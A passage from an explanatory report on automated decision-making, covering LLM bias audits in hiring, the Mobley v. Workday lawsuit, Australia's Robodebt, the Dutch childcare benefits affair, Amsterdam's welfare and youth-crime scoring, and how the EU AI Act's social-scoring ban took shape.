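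Amazon's engineers made the program neutral to those terms, but they could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the program worked poorly. According to Dastin's sources, it often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random.

Dastin reported that Amazon's recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. In many retellings, however, the AI rejected women for years until somebody noticed. No public record shows that a particular woman was denied a job because of it. The retellings also leave out that the program recommended unqualified candidates. This matters to anyone buying such a tool, because an employer could remove all the bias from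 a program like Amazon's and it could still be bad at picking staff.

The retellings are right that a program can learn discrimination from past decisions without anybody intending it. But the program in that case was trained on one company's old résumés. The language models that employers can now buy are trained on huge amounts of general text, then trained again to behave in ways that people approve of, so researchers had to test them separately.

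### Audits of language models

Most of these tests copy a method that economists used on human recruiters. Researchers make pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of race or sex, usually the name, and compare the responses. In one experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points.

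The newest audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), examined salary estimates. The researchers took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. They gave all 29,808 versions to five language models, telling them to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated an average of $899 more for the male versions when acting as an ordinary recruiter. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

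The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. Men's résumés contained words such as "decisive", while women's contained words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these terms. Keita and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately from that of name, title and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four of the models. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, where they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. A woman who described herself as decisive would therefore have narrowed the gap.

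The wording of a job advert can also affect how AI models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Adverts that used assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores the models gave to women, and warmer language partly reversed this. Coded language that signals exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates by a larger amount. The main cause of these differences was an explicit label that told the model which group the candidate belonged to. Real résumés rarely include such a label, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

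*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) came closest to testing rejection itself. The researchers used 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs and made up pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. They asked 14 models whether each candidate should get a phone interview, "yes" or "no". Dropping incomplete adverts left 24,024 pairs per model.

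The race gap is easy to calculate from the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names

The name did not affect the answer in the other 94 percent of pairs. The gap is almost exactly the 2.1 points that economists found among human recruiters. Gao and colleagues instead compare it with 1.6 points, the human gap after adjusting for employer and occupation.

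Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White names. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the twelve newer models with complete data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues think changes in how companies train their models to behave probably explain the reversal. That is plausible, but only one of their 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023, so it is the only "before" model in the comparison. They also gave the models only the job title, employer, location and date from each advert, much less than a real screening program would have.

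A DeepSeek model in Gao's audit invited women to interview more often than men, while a DeepSeek model in Keita's audit, perhaps a different version, gave men higher salaries. These results may both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because a model could favour women when selecting candidates for interview and still give them lower salaries. One number therefore can't summarise a model's bias, and an employer that checks only who gets an interview could miss a difference in pay.

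Simply telling a model to be fair may not help. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions stopped working once they added realistic details about the company and the job. Interview rates differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That gap is far larger than the one among human recruiters and favours the opposite groups from those most people expect, so a regulator who looked only for the bias in the Amazon story would miss it.

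These experiments did not measure how many applicants employers reject or whether the models choose good workers. They also tested general-purpose models rather than the products employers buy, which may add their own instructions and checks.

### A trial of AI interviewers

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Henkel tested AI interviews in a real hiring process. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice program, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision.

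Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers than those interviewed by a person, and 18 percent more of them started work. The share still employed after a month was also 17 percent higher, so the extra offers do not seem to have gone to worse workers. When applicants had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

The experiment covered one kind of job in one country, where employers need large numbers of staff, and an interview gives people a chance to speak that a résumé filter doesn't. But more people got jobs in the experiment, and it is the clearest evidence that AI can change who gets hired even when a person makes the final decision.

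### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit about AI screening began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

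A fast rejection is weak evidence of AI. A knockout question can end an application in seconds, and a recruiter may close a job on the day somebody applies. A hundred rejections in a row are also less surprising than they sound. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A hundred straight rejections would still be very unlikely if everyone had the same one-in-13 chance each time, but some people apply for jobs that are much harder to get.

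The case against Workday depends on "disparate impact", a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended it to. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue.

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains how Lin dealt with this argument in July 2024. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its program takes no part in the choice. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, so the plaintiffs could sue Workday as the employers' agent.

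In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. Workday had objected that its AI cannot reject anyone without some involvement by the employer. Lin replied that the AI could take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone, and that someone with a "low" match score, for example, could count as having been denied a recommendation. The collective does not cover people screened only on the employer's own criteria.

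In this ruling, the judge considered only whether the plaintiffs' allegations were plausible enough to notify other applicants. She had not decided whether Workday's AI tools discriminate, and still had not by November 2026. News of the ruling could easily give the impression that a court had found the tools biased.

The claims against Workday have grown since. In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to people in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability. Many employers in the Harvard and Accenture survey filtered on such gaps themselves, so the court may have to decide whether a gap counted against an applicant because of Workday's software or the employer's own rule. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans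 because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

Workday argues that the federal law against age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, the trade publication HR Dive reports, while the California court where Mobley sued rejected it in 2017. If Workday wins on this point, the federal age claim could fail even if its software's scores put older people at a disadvantage.

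In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class action, which would cover people who had not signed up. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argued that for most of these people there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored them.

The company also pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a good reason not to assume a rejection came from AI, but it doesn't show the features are harmless. People who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly experienced rejection, so their accounts would be much the same for both groups of employers. A proper test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

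The plaintiffs have not been able to make that comparison. Their expert did not analyse age because the data they received did not include it. Lin's court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant records, finding that they belong to the employers. It also ruled that Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are confidential, because the company's lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

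### Does a person still decide?

The usual correction to the popular account, that software sorts applications and people make the decisions, is not always true. Assaf wrote in 2020 that "a human rejects the applicants", and Enhancv's co-founder said much the same in 2026. This was never quite true for knockout questions, and for ranking it depends on how recruiters use the list. A recruiter who reads all 40 applications for a job makes the decision regardless of the scores, but one who reads only the top 20 of 1,000 leaves most of the decision to the software.

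College Recruiter (2026), a job board, states the objection this way: "If the gatekeeper doesn't let you in the building, the gatekeeper rejected you." This fairly describes what happened to Maria. It applies equally to a recruiter who reads applications in order of arrival, though few people would say they had been rejected by the order.

A score can put the same people at a disadvantage repeatedly, whereas someone who applies late for one job can apply early for the next. If many employers use the same model, and it underrates people with unusual careers, those people will be near the bottom of each employer's list. Human recruiters have prejudices too, but they don't all have the same ones.

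Language models also make the correction weaker. An employer chooses the words in a keyword filter and can look them up later, but a language model may respond to features that nobody chose. For example, four models in the test by Keita and colleagues gave higher salaries to "decisive" candidates. A recruiter who sees only that someone is a "fair" match can't notice this. The recruiter still makes the decision, but bases it partly on a judgement they can't check.

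How often this happens is unknown. Fourteen of Enhancv's 25 recruiters said they ignored scores, and most employers in the Workday filings had not switched on the disputed features. This suggests that many recruiters were still working without AI scores, though neither finding comes from a representative sample or a disinterested source. Employers could answer the question much better, because their systems can record each application's score and whether anyone opened it.

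A mistake in either direction can lead to regulation that misses the problem. A ban on automatic rejection would not have helped Maria, because a recruiter sent her the email. If a rule required a person to approve every rejection, employers could comply by having someone approve 380 at once. On the other hand, a bias audit of the AI would not cover a six-month rule that an employer had written into its filters.

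According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether AI scores of job applicants fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports. The answer doesn't depend on who makes the hiring decision. The law generally lets people see what a report contains and dispute mistakes. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find out whether software had scored them, which most of the 15,000 people in the Workday collective still don't know.

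## Public inquiries into automated welfare decisions

Governments use software to decide who gets benefits, whose claims to check and who must pay money back. Only 18 percent of British adults in the Ada Lovelace survey had heard of AI being used in welfare assessments. But when one of these systems causes a scandal, commentators often blame AI even if the fault lay elsewhere. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple division, not AI, and officials went ahead with it after government lawyers had warned that the method might not be legal. The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved an algorithm that learned from data, but the enormous debts came from a harsh repayment rule and officials' decisions.

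### The arithmetic of Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it worked like this:

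1. Software compared the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had declared.
2. If the two didn't match, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, or simply confirmed the yearly total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
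4. If the average was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the department treated the difference as a debt, and could add a 10 percent penalty.

Suppose a cook called Tom earns A$13,000 between July and December, or A$1,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. Then the restaurant closes. For the next 13 fortnights he earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives A$600 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. The scheme would calculate:

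- Average income: 13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight
- Debt for the idle months: 175 × 13 = A$2,275, or A$2,502.50 with the penalty

Tom owes nothing. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they were out of work, but the software counted half of Tom's wages in months when he earned nothing.

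Averaging can also work in a recipient's favour. If Tom had drawn a reduced benefit while he was working, averaging would have lowered his assessed income in those fortnights from A$1,000 to A$500 and indicated that the government had underpaid him. The University of Wollongong's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land* points out that the calculation should have produced credits as well as debts. The article explains the mathematics but still calls the method an "artificial intelligence (AI) algorithm".

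The program did not learn from data, and its calculation was simple enough for Tom to do by hand. Anton van den Hengel, the director of an Australian AI research centre, says in Bushell-Embling (2023), *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, that "there was no AI used at all." He has an obvious interest in defending the technology, but the commission's description of the method supports his claim.

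Automation still mattered because it let the department pursue far more people with less checking by staff. The department had compared the same kinds of records for years, but staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, and they asked employers for details before claiming a debt. In late 2016 the new scheme was sending out 20,000 notices a week. Its savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters, many of which went to old addresses. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in pilots, so officials could have expected averaging to be the normal outcome. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

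### Two inquiries, two answers

The royal commission collected more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, which allowed it to trace who had known what. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

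The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had missed this in an earlier inquiry into the scheme in 2017. Officials told him they had dealt with the lawyers' concerns by letting recipients correct the figures, but the original plan had already allowed that. He concluded that the scheme's rules matched the law, and for the next two years ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

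Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but kept using averages. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them. In 2018 a law firm advised that averaging was not permissible, but the government never had the draft advice finalised. The government gave up the method in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised against it and two recipients had gone to court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

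The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Two are about automated decisions, while thirteen are about government lawyers and how departments handle their advice. This suggests that the commission attributed the failure more to legal advice and its handling than to automation.

It also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four people. Compelling people to answer an inquiry's questions can make it harder to convict them. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions from its investigation.

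### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes the story of a student with three children under six who received a bill for more than €100,000.

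The affair had at least three causes. One was a risk classification model that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. DutchNews (2021) reported that one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

Another cause was the repayment law, which the tax authority and the courts interpreted as all or nothing. If a parent received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share of the fees, she had to repay the full €10,000.

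Officials made things worse by stopping payments to whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency, before establishing that each parent had done anything wrong, and by refusing payment plans to many who could not pay at once. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the law.

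Amnesty International has described the model's role in two ways. Its Dutch-language FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Its press statement, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), says that tens of thousands of people were falsely accused "as a result" of the profiling in the algorithm's design. Other accounts tend to follow the press statement. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, for example, says that an algorithm "played a leading role".

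The more modest version fits the facts better. A high score could lead officials to check a parent, but it did not determine how much she had to repay. If the tax authority had picked the same parent at random, it would still have demanded €10,000 over a missing €500. The Netherlands needed to fix both the repayment law and the model, because a fairer law would not have stopped the model from singling out people without Dutch citizenship.

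### Welfare scores in other European systems

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, has investigated welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries. It found that Rotterdam's algorithm was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and the city suspended it. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam admits that it never tested for such bias, and the French family benefits agency admits that it never audited its model.

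Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that the French agency scores recipients to decide whom to investigate, and wanted the EU's ban on social scoring to cover such systems. Mark and Morison (2025) report in *Governing AI Decision-Making* that the agency at first refused to release the code because this would "give fraudsters the keys".

According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Denmark uses an algorithm called Really Single to predict whether people who claim extra money for living alone have a partner. One person told Amnesty that being investigated was like "sitting at the end of the gun". Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's warning that Denmark's fraud algorithms could lead to discrimination and excessive monitoring. Amnesty's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), published the same month, described discriminatory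 fraud checks on Dutch students.

These investigations show that several countries use welfare scoring and that some agencies never checked it for bias. The systems investigated are not a fair sample. Lighthouse says its earlier reporting covered the worst cases, and campaigners have little reason to study a system that nobody complains about.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Reporters were able to study Amsterdam, a city that had tried to do better. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, because more than half of those into applications found no wrongdoing. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm whose workings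 people can inspect.

Lighthouse obtained the model, and the city ran the reporters' tests on confidential data. The first version gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those whose application was fine | 25.9% | 43.9% |
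| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have equalised all four measures. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, against 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, closing the gap on one measure creates a gap on another. The difference may partly reflect prejudice, since city employees had decided which applications deserved investigation.

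The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones, and did the reverse for applications that had been fine. This nearly removed the gap between the two groups but widened the gap between full-time parents and other people.

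In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. With so few applications, some of these differences may have been due to chance. But the model also flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly better at finding those who warranted it. One likely reason is that over half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

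The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €535,000. It went back to caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would apply even to an unbiased model.

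Official descriptions of a system can stay in place after the evidence no longer supports them. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government database called the Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model can judge better than a staff member which applications to investigate.

### Amsterdam's list of children

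Amsterdam also keeps lists of young people for crime prevention. The Top600, which began in 2011, covers repeat offenders. The city later added the Top400 for minors it considers at risk of serious crime, even if they have committed no offence. PILP-NJCM, a Dutch human rights litigation project, reports that the criteria included having changed primary school three times, and that younger siblings could be included without meeting the criteria. Being a victim or witness of domestic violence could also count, according to EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026). Police, schools and "street coaches" then monitored the children closely.

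MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong* (2022) cited Amsterdam as an example of a real ranking system that Western politicians overlooked while worrying about China. It says the authorities there used an algorithm to rank young people by their likelihood of becoming criminals. The example is a good one, but this description exaggerates the software's role. An algorithm called ProKid+ helped add 125 children and young people to the list, and the city used it for only two years. The rest of the list was based on officials' written descriptions of what they thought a future criminal looked like.

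According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, staff can reverse a selection at several stages and the risks are low. The risks it lists consist "mainly of being wrongly included" or wrongly excluded. Wrongful inclusion is serious for a child, because the police then watch that child.

It is also unclear whether the lists prevent crime. Research for the justice ministry found that young people on the Top600 reoffended slightly more often than a comparison group, according to DutchNews' *Amsterdam Top 600 youth crime prevention project flops* (2023). This finding does not show that the list caused the difference, and it does not cover the Top400. NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reports that the city planned to rename and change the Top600 from 2026.

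### Why rules for "AI" can miss the problem

Inquiries usually begin after somebody has noticed harm. They can establish who was responsible and what a system did to people, but not how many similar systems exist or how many work well. Public registers don't provide those figures either. Mark and Morison cite a finding that only 5 percent of the AI systems reported in the Netherlands appear in the national register. A complete register of AI systems would still have left out Robodebt, which did not use AI.

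A law limited to systems that learn from data would have covered Smart Check, which Amsterdam abandoned after a short pilot, but not most of the Top400 criteria or the income averaging that took money from 381,000 Australians. An agency that wanted to avoid such a law could replace its model with a fixed list of characteristics it considers suspicious. Amsterdam and Leiden once used such a list, the Fraud Scorecard, which included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender.

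The royal commission therefore proposed a legal framework for any kind of automation in government services. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they use it, offer a clear way to have a decision reviewed, and open their "business rules and algorithms" to independent experts. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from a Senate inquiry into AI, uses a similarly broad definition that includes software that only recommends a decision or guides an official through the facts.

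A broader definition alone would not have stopped Robodebt, which already broke the law on benefits. Publishing its rules might have helped more. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme for the commission, warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

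Australia still had no such framework for automated decision-making in September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government had made this framework one of its five AI safety priorities. Classing it as AI safety will do no harm if the eventual law also covers software that does only simple arithmetic, such as dividing by 26.

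In October the government confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. Brookes (2026) reports in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* that it had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled computer system and failures to carry out social security policy. Officials promised IT changes and better staff training, but welfare advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

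## How the popular accounts entered the text of laws

The popular account of Chinese social credit very probably helped to produce the European Union's ban on social scoring, the practice of rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse because of the rating. The first draft of the ban closely matches that account, and the EU commissioner responsible pointed to China when he defended the ban. Legislators then rewrote it, and the version they passed in 2024 fits some European welfare fraud scores better than it fits most of what China does.

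The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a few practices. A larger number of "high-risk" uses, including software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, remain legal, but the companies and authorities behind them have to check the quality of their data, keep technical records and have a person oversee the results.

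### How the ban changed between drafts

In 2019 an expert group wrote ethical guidelines on AI for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. According to the Brussels legal scholar Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, the group treated scores used in a single field as common practice and was more worried about a general rating of people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" in all aspects of life.

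The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) addressed this worry by proposing to ban public authorities, and anyone acting for them, from using AI to rate people's "trustworthiness" over time if the score led to certain kinds of bad treatment. A recital, a passage explaining a law's purpose, described the target as scoring "for general purpose".

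The EU's data protection authorities suggested that the ban should cover private companies too. By November 2021 the member governments were discussing a draft that did this, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The European Parliament took the same position in spring 2023. The final ban, Article 5(1)(c), no longer mentions trustworthiness or general purpose, and it applies to everyone. It forbids an AI system if all of these are true:

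- The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
- The resulting score leads to worse treatment of a person or group.
- That treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission explained in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* how it interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page on the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

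One example in the guidelines is a town that uses AI to rate how trustworthy its residents are. Residents score badly if they volunteer too little, return library books late, put their rubbish out on the wrong day or delay paying local taxes. The town then blacklists people with low scores, withdraws their benefits and watches them more closely. Legislators had taken the word "trustworthiness" out of the law, but it reappears in this example. Another example matches the popular account of China almost item by item. In it, a government rates all its citizens on their social life, online activity, shopping and bill payments, so people with low scores struggle to travel, rent a flat or find a job.

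### The evidence that China inspired the ban

The most direct evidence is a June 2023 statement by Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner. He gave social scoring as an example of a risky use of AI, said that "China uses it to control individuals", and added that the Commission was proposing to ban such uses in Europe. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, also cited the Chinese practice when it asked for a stronger ban. Brussee wrote in *China's digital paradox* that the Commission "appeared inspired by Western depictions" of the Chinese system.

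The first draft's ban on public authorities rating people's general trustworthiness also makes more sense as a response to stories about China than to European practice. A drafter thinking mainly about Europe would probably have started with benefit fraud or credit, where authorities and banks already scored people for narrow purposes.

But the Act's official text never names China. Breton was speaking two years after the Commission published its proposal, so his statement shows how he explained the ban to the public, not necessarily what the drafters had in mind. The expert group's objection to rating people's morals would justify a ban even if no country had ever tried it.

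It is also unclear why legislators dropped the two terms. They may have realised that the Chinese system was not what they had imagined, or they may have decided that "trustworthiness" was too vague and that a company's score can hurt people as much as a government's. The second explanation better fits the extension to companies, because the data protection authorities had recommended it before the member governments took it up.

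### Three scores under the ban

The conditions in Article 5(1)(c) are easier to follow with examples. Small changes to a score can decide whether the ban applies:

| Score | Probably banned | Probably allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal points scheme | AI combines residents' library, rubbish and tax records, and people with low scores lose benefits | Clerks add up the same points on a spreadsheet |
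| Bank credit score | An employer buys the score and uses it to reject job applicants | The bank uses income, spending and debts to decide on a loan |
| Welfare fraud score | AI picks people to investigate partly by their spouse's nationality or their internet connection | AI uses lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit |

The town in the first row breaks both parts of the last condition, because library records have nothing to do with welfare and losing benefits over a late book is disproportionate. But the AI Act covers only AI, and many officials in China's model cities kept their social credit records in Excel. A European town that copied their methods might not break the Act, although data protection law could still stop it.

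A scheme that only gives rewards is harder to classify. If residents with high scores get cheap bus tickets, everyone else pays more. For this reason, the European Commission accepts that the ban may cover rewards. But it allows an online shop to give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, because other customers can still use the normal process. Most of the Chinese points schemes, which offered small rewards to people who signed up, seem closer to the faster refunds than to the cheap bus tickets.

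The ban also does not cover company scores, unless the score combines the behaviour of individual people and affects them directly. An EU country could therefore copy most of China's company files without breaking Article 5(1)(c). It could probably copy the judgment defaulter list too, since judges decide who goes on it and no AI has to score anybody.

When the bank uses it, the score in the right-hand column is high-risk but legal. Genicot argues that the same score can become illegal when someone else uses it. In the United States, Canada and Britain, landlords, employers and car insurers have used credit scores that credit agencies designed for lenders. If an EU employer used an AI-based score this way, it would be treating people worse in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It would not matter that the credit agency never intended the score for hiring.

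Genicot bases part of this argument on a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score. The court held that producing the score could itself count as an automated decision, because banks relied so heavily on it. The ruling concerned data protection law, but the Commission applies the same reasoning to social scoring. A scoring agency therefore can't escape the ban just because a different organisation turns people away. A similar question about who makes the decision came up in the American case against Workday.

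Whether Article 5(1)(c) bans a welfare score depends largely on which data the agency uses. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which used data such as assets and earlier benefits, would have had a good chance of passing the relevance test, even though its first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The article doesn't automatically ban a biased score, although such a score may break discrimination law.

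The guidelines also give the example of a tax authority that scores parents for childcare benefit fraud, using criteria such as low income and dual nationality. The authority stops their payments, demands money back and refuses them normal payment plans. The Commission counts this as banned and links it in a footnote to the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The Commission writes that "such scoring" causes families to fall heavily into debt, but a repayment rule led to the Dutch debts, and the ban would leave a rule like it in place.

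### The dispute over "thin air"

In November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, Brussee told MIT Technology Review that the EU was "essentially banning thin air". He was right that China had no national score. He also worried that the myth hides more invasive Chinese surveillance, but an EU law can't regulate cameras in Chinese cities. Believing the myth would harm Europeans' understanding of China more than their AI rules.

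Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed that the Chinese system was a myth but was more concerned about extending the ban to companies. He argued in *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector* that private scores help consumers. Lenders use them to judge borrowers, and passengers use ratings to choose drivers. The streaming site Twitch bans users for offences they commit offline, and the company that owns Tinder can ban someone from all its dating apps.

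Most of these practices seem to fall outside the ban in the final text. The Commission's guidelines exclude star ratings that customers give, credit scores based on financial data, and platforms' safety checks if the data are relevant and the penalty is proportionate. Twitch's rule is the most interesting of Grady's examples because it punishes users for what they did outside Twitch. The ban would not apply if staff decided each case themselves after a serious offence, but it might if AI scored users on their offline lives.

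In October 2023, Human Rights Watch and two European digital rights groups, La Quadrature du Net and EDRi, argued that the EU should ban social scoring by AI in all circumstances, because a good result for one person implies a worse one for somebody else. They cited France's benefit fraud scores, an Austrian system that rated unemployed people and controlled their access to job support, and the Dutch program SyRI. SyRI, by then out of use, had combined government records on work, housing and debts to find possible fraud. The EU's draft rules treated most such systems as high-risk, which meant that agencies could keep using them.

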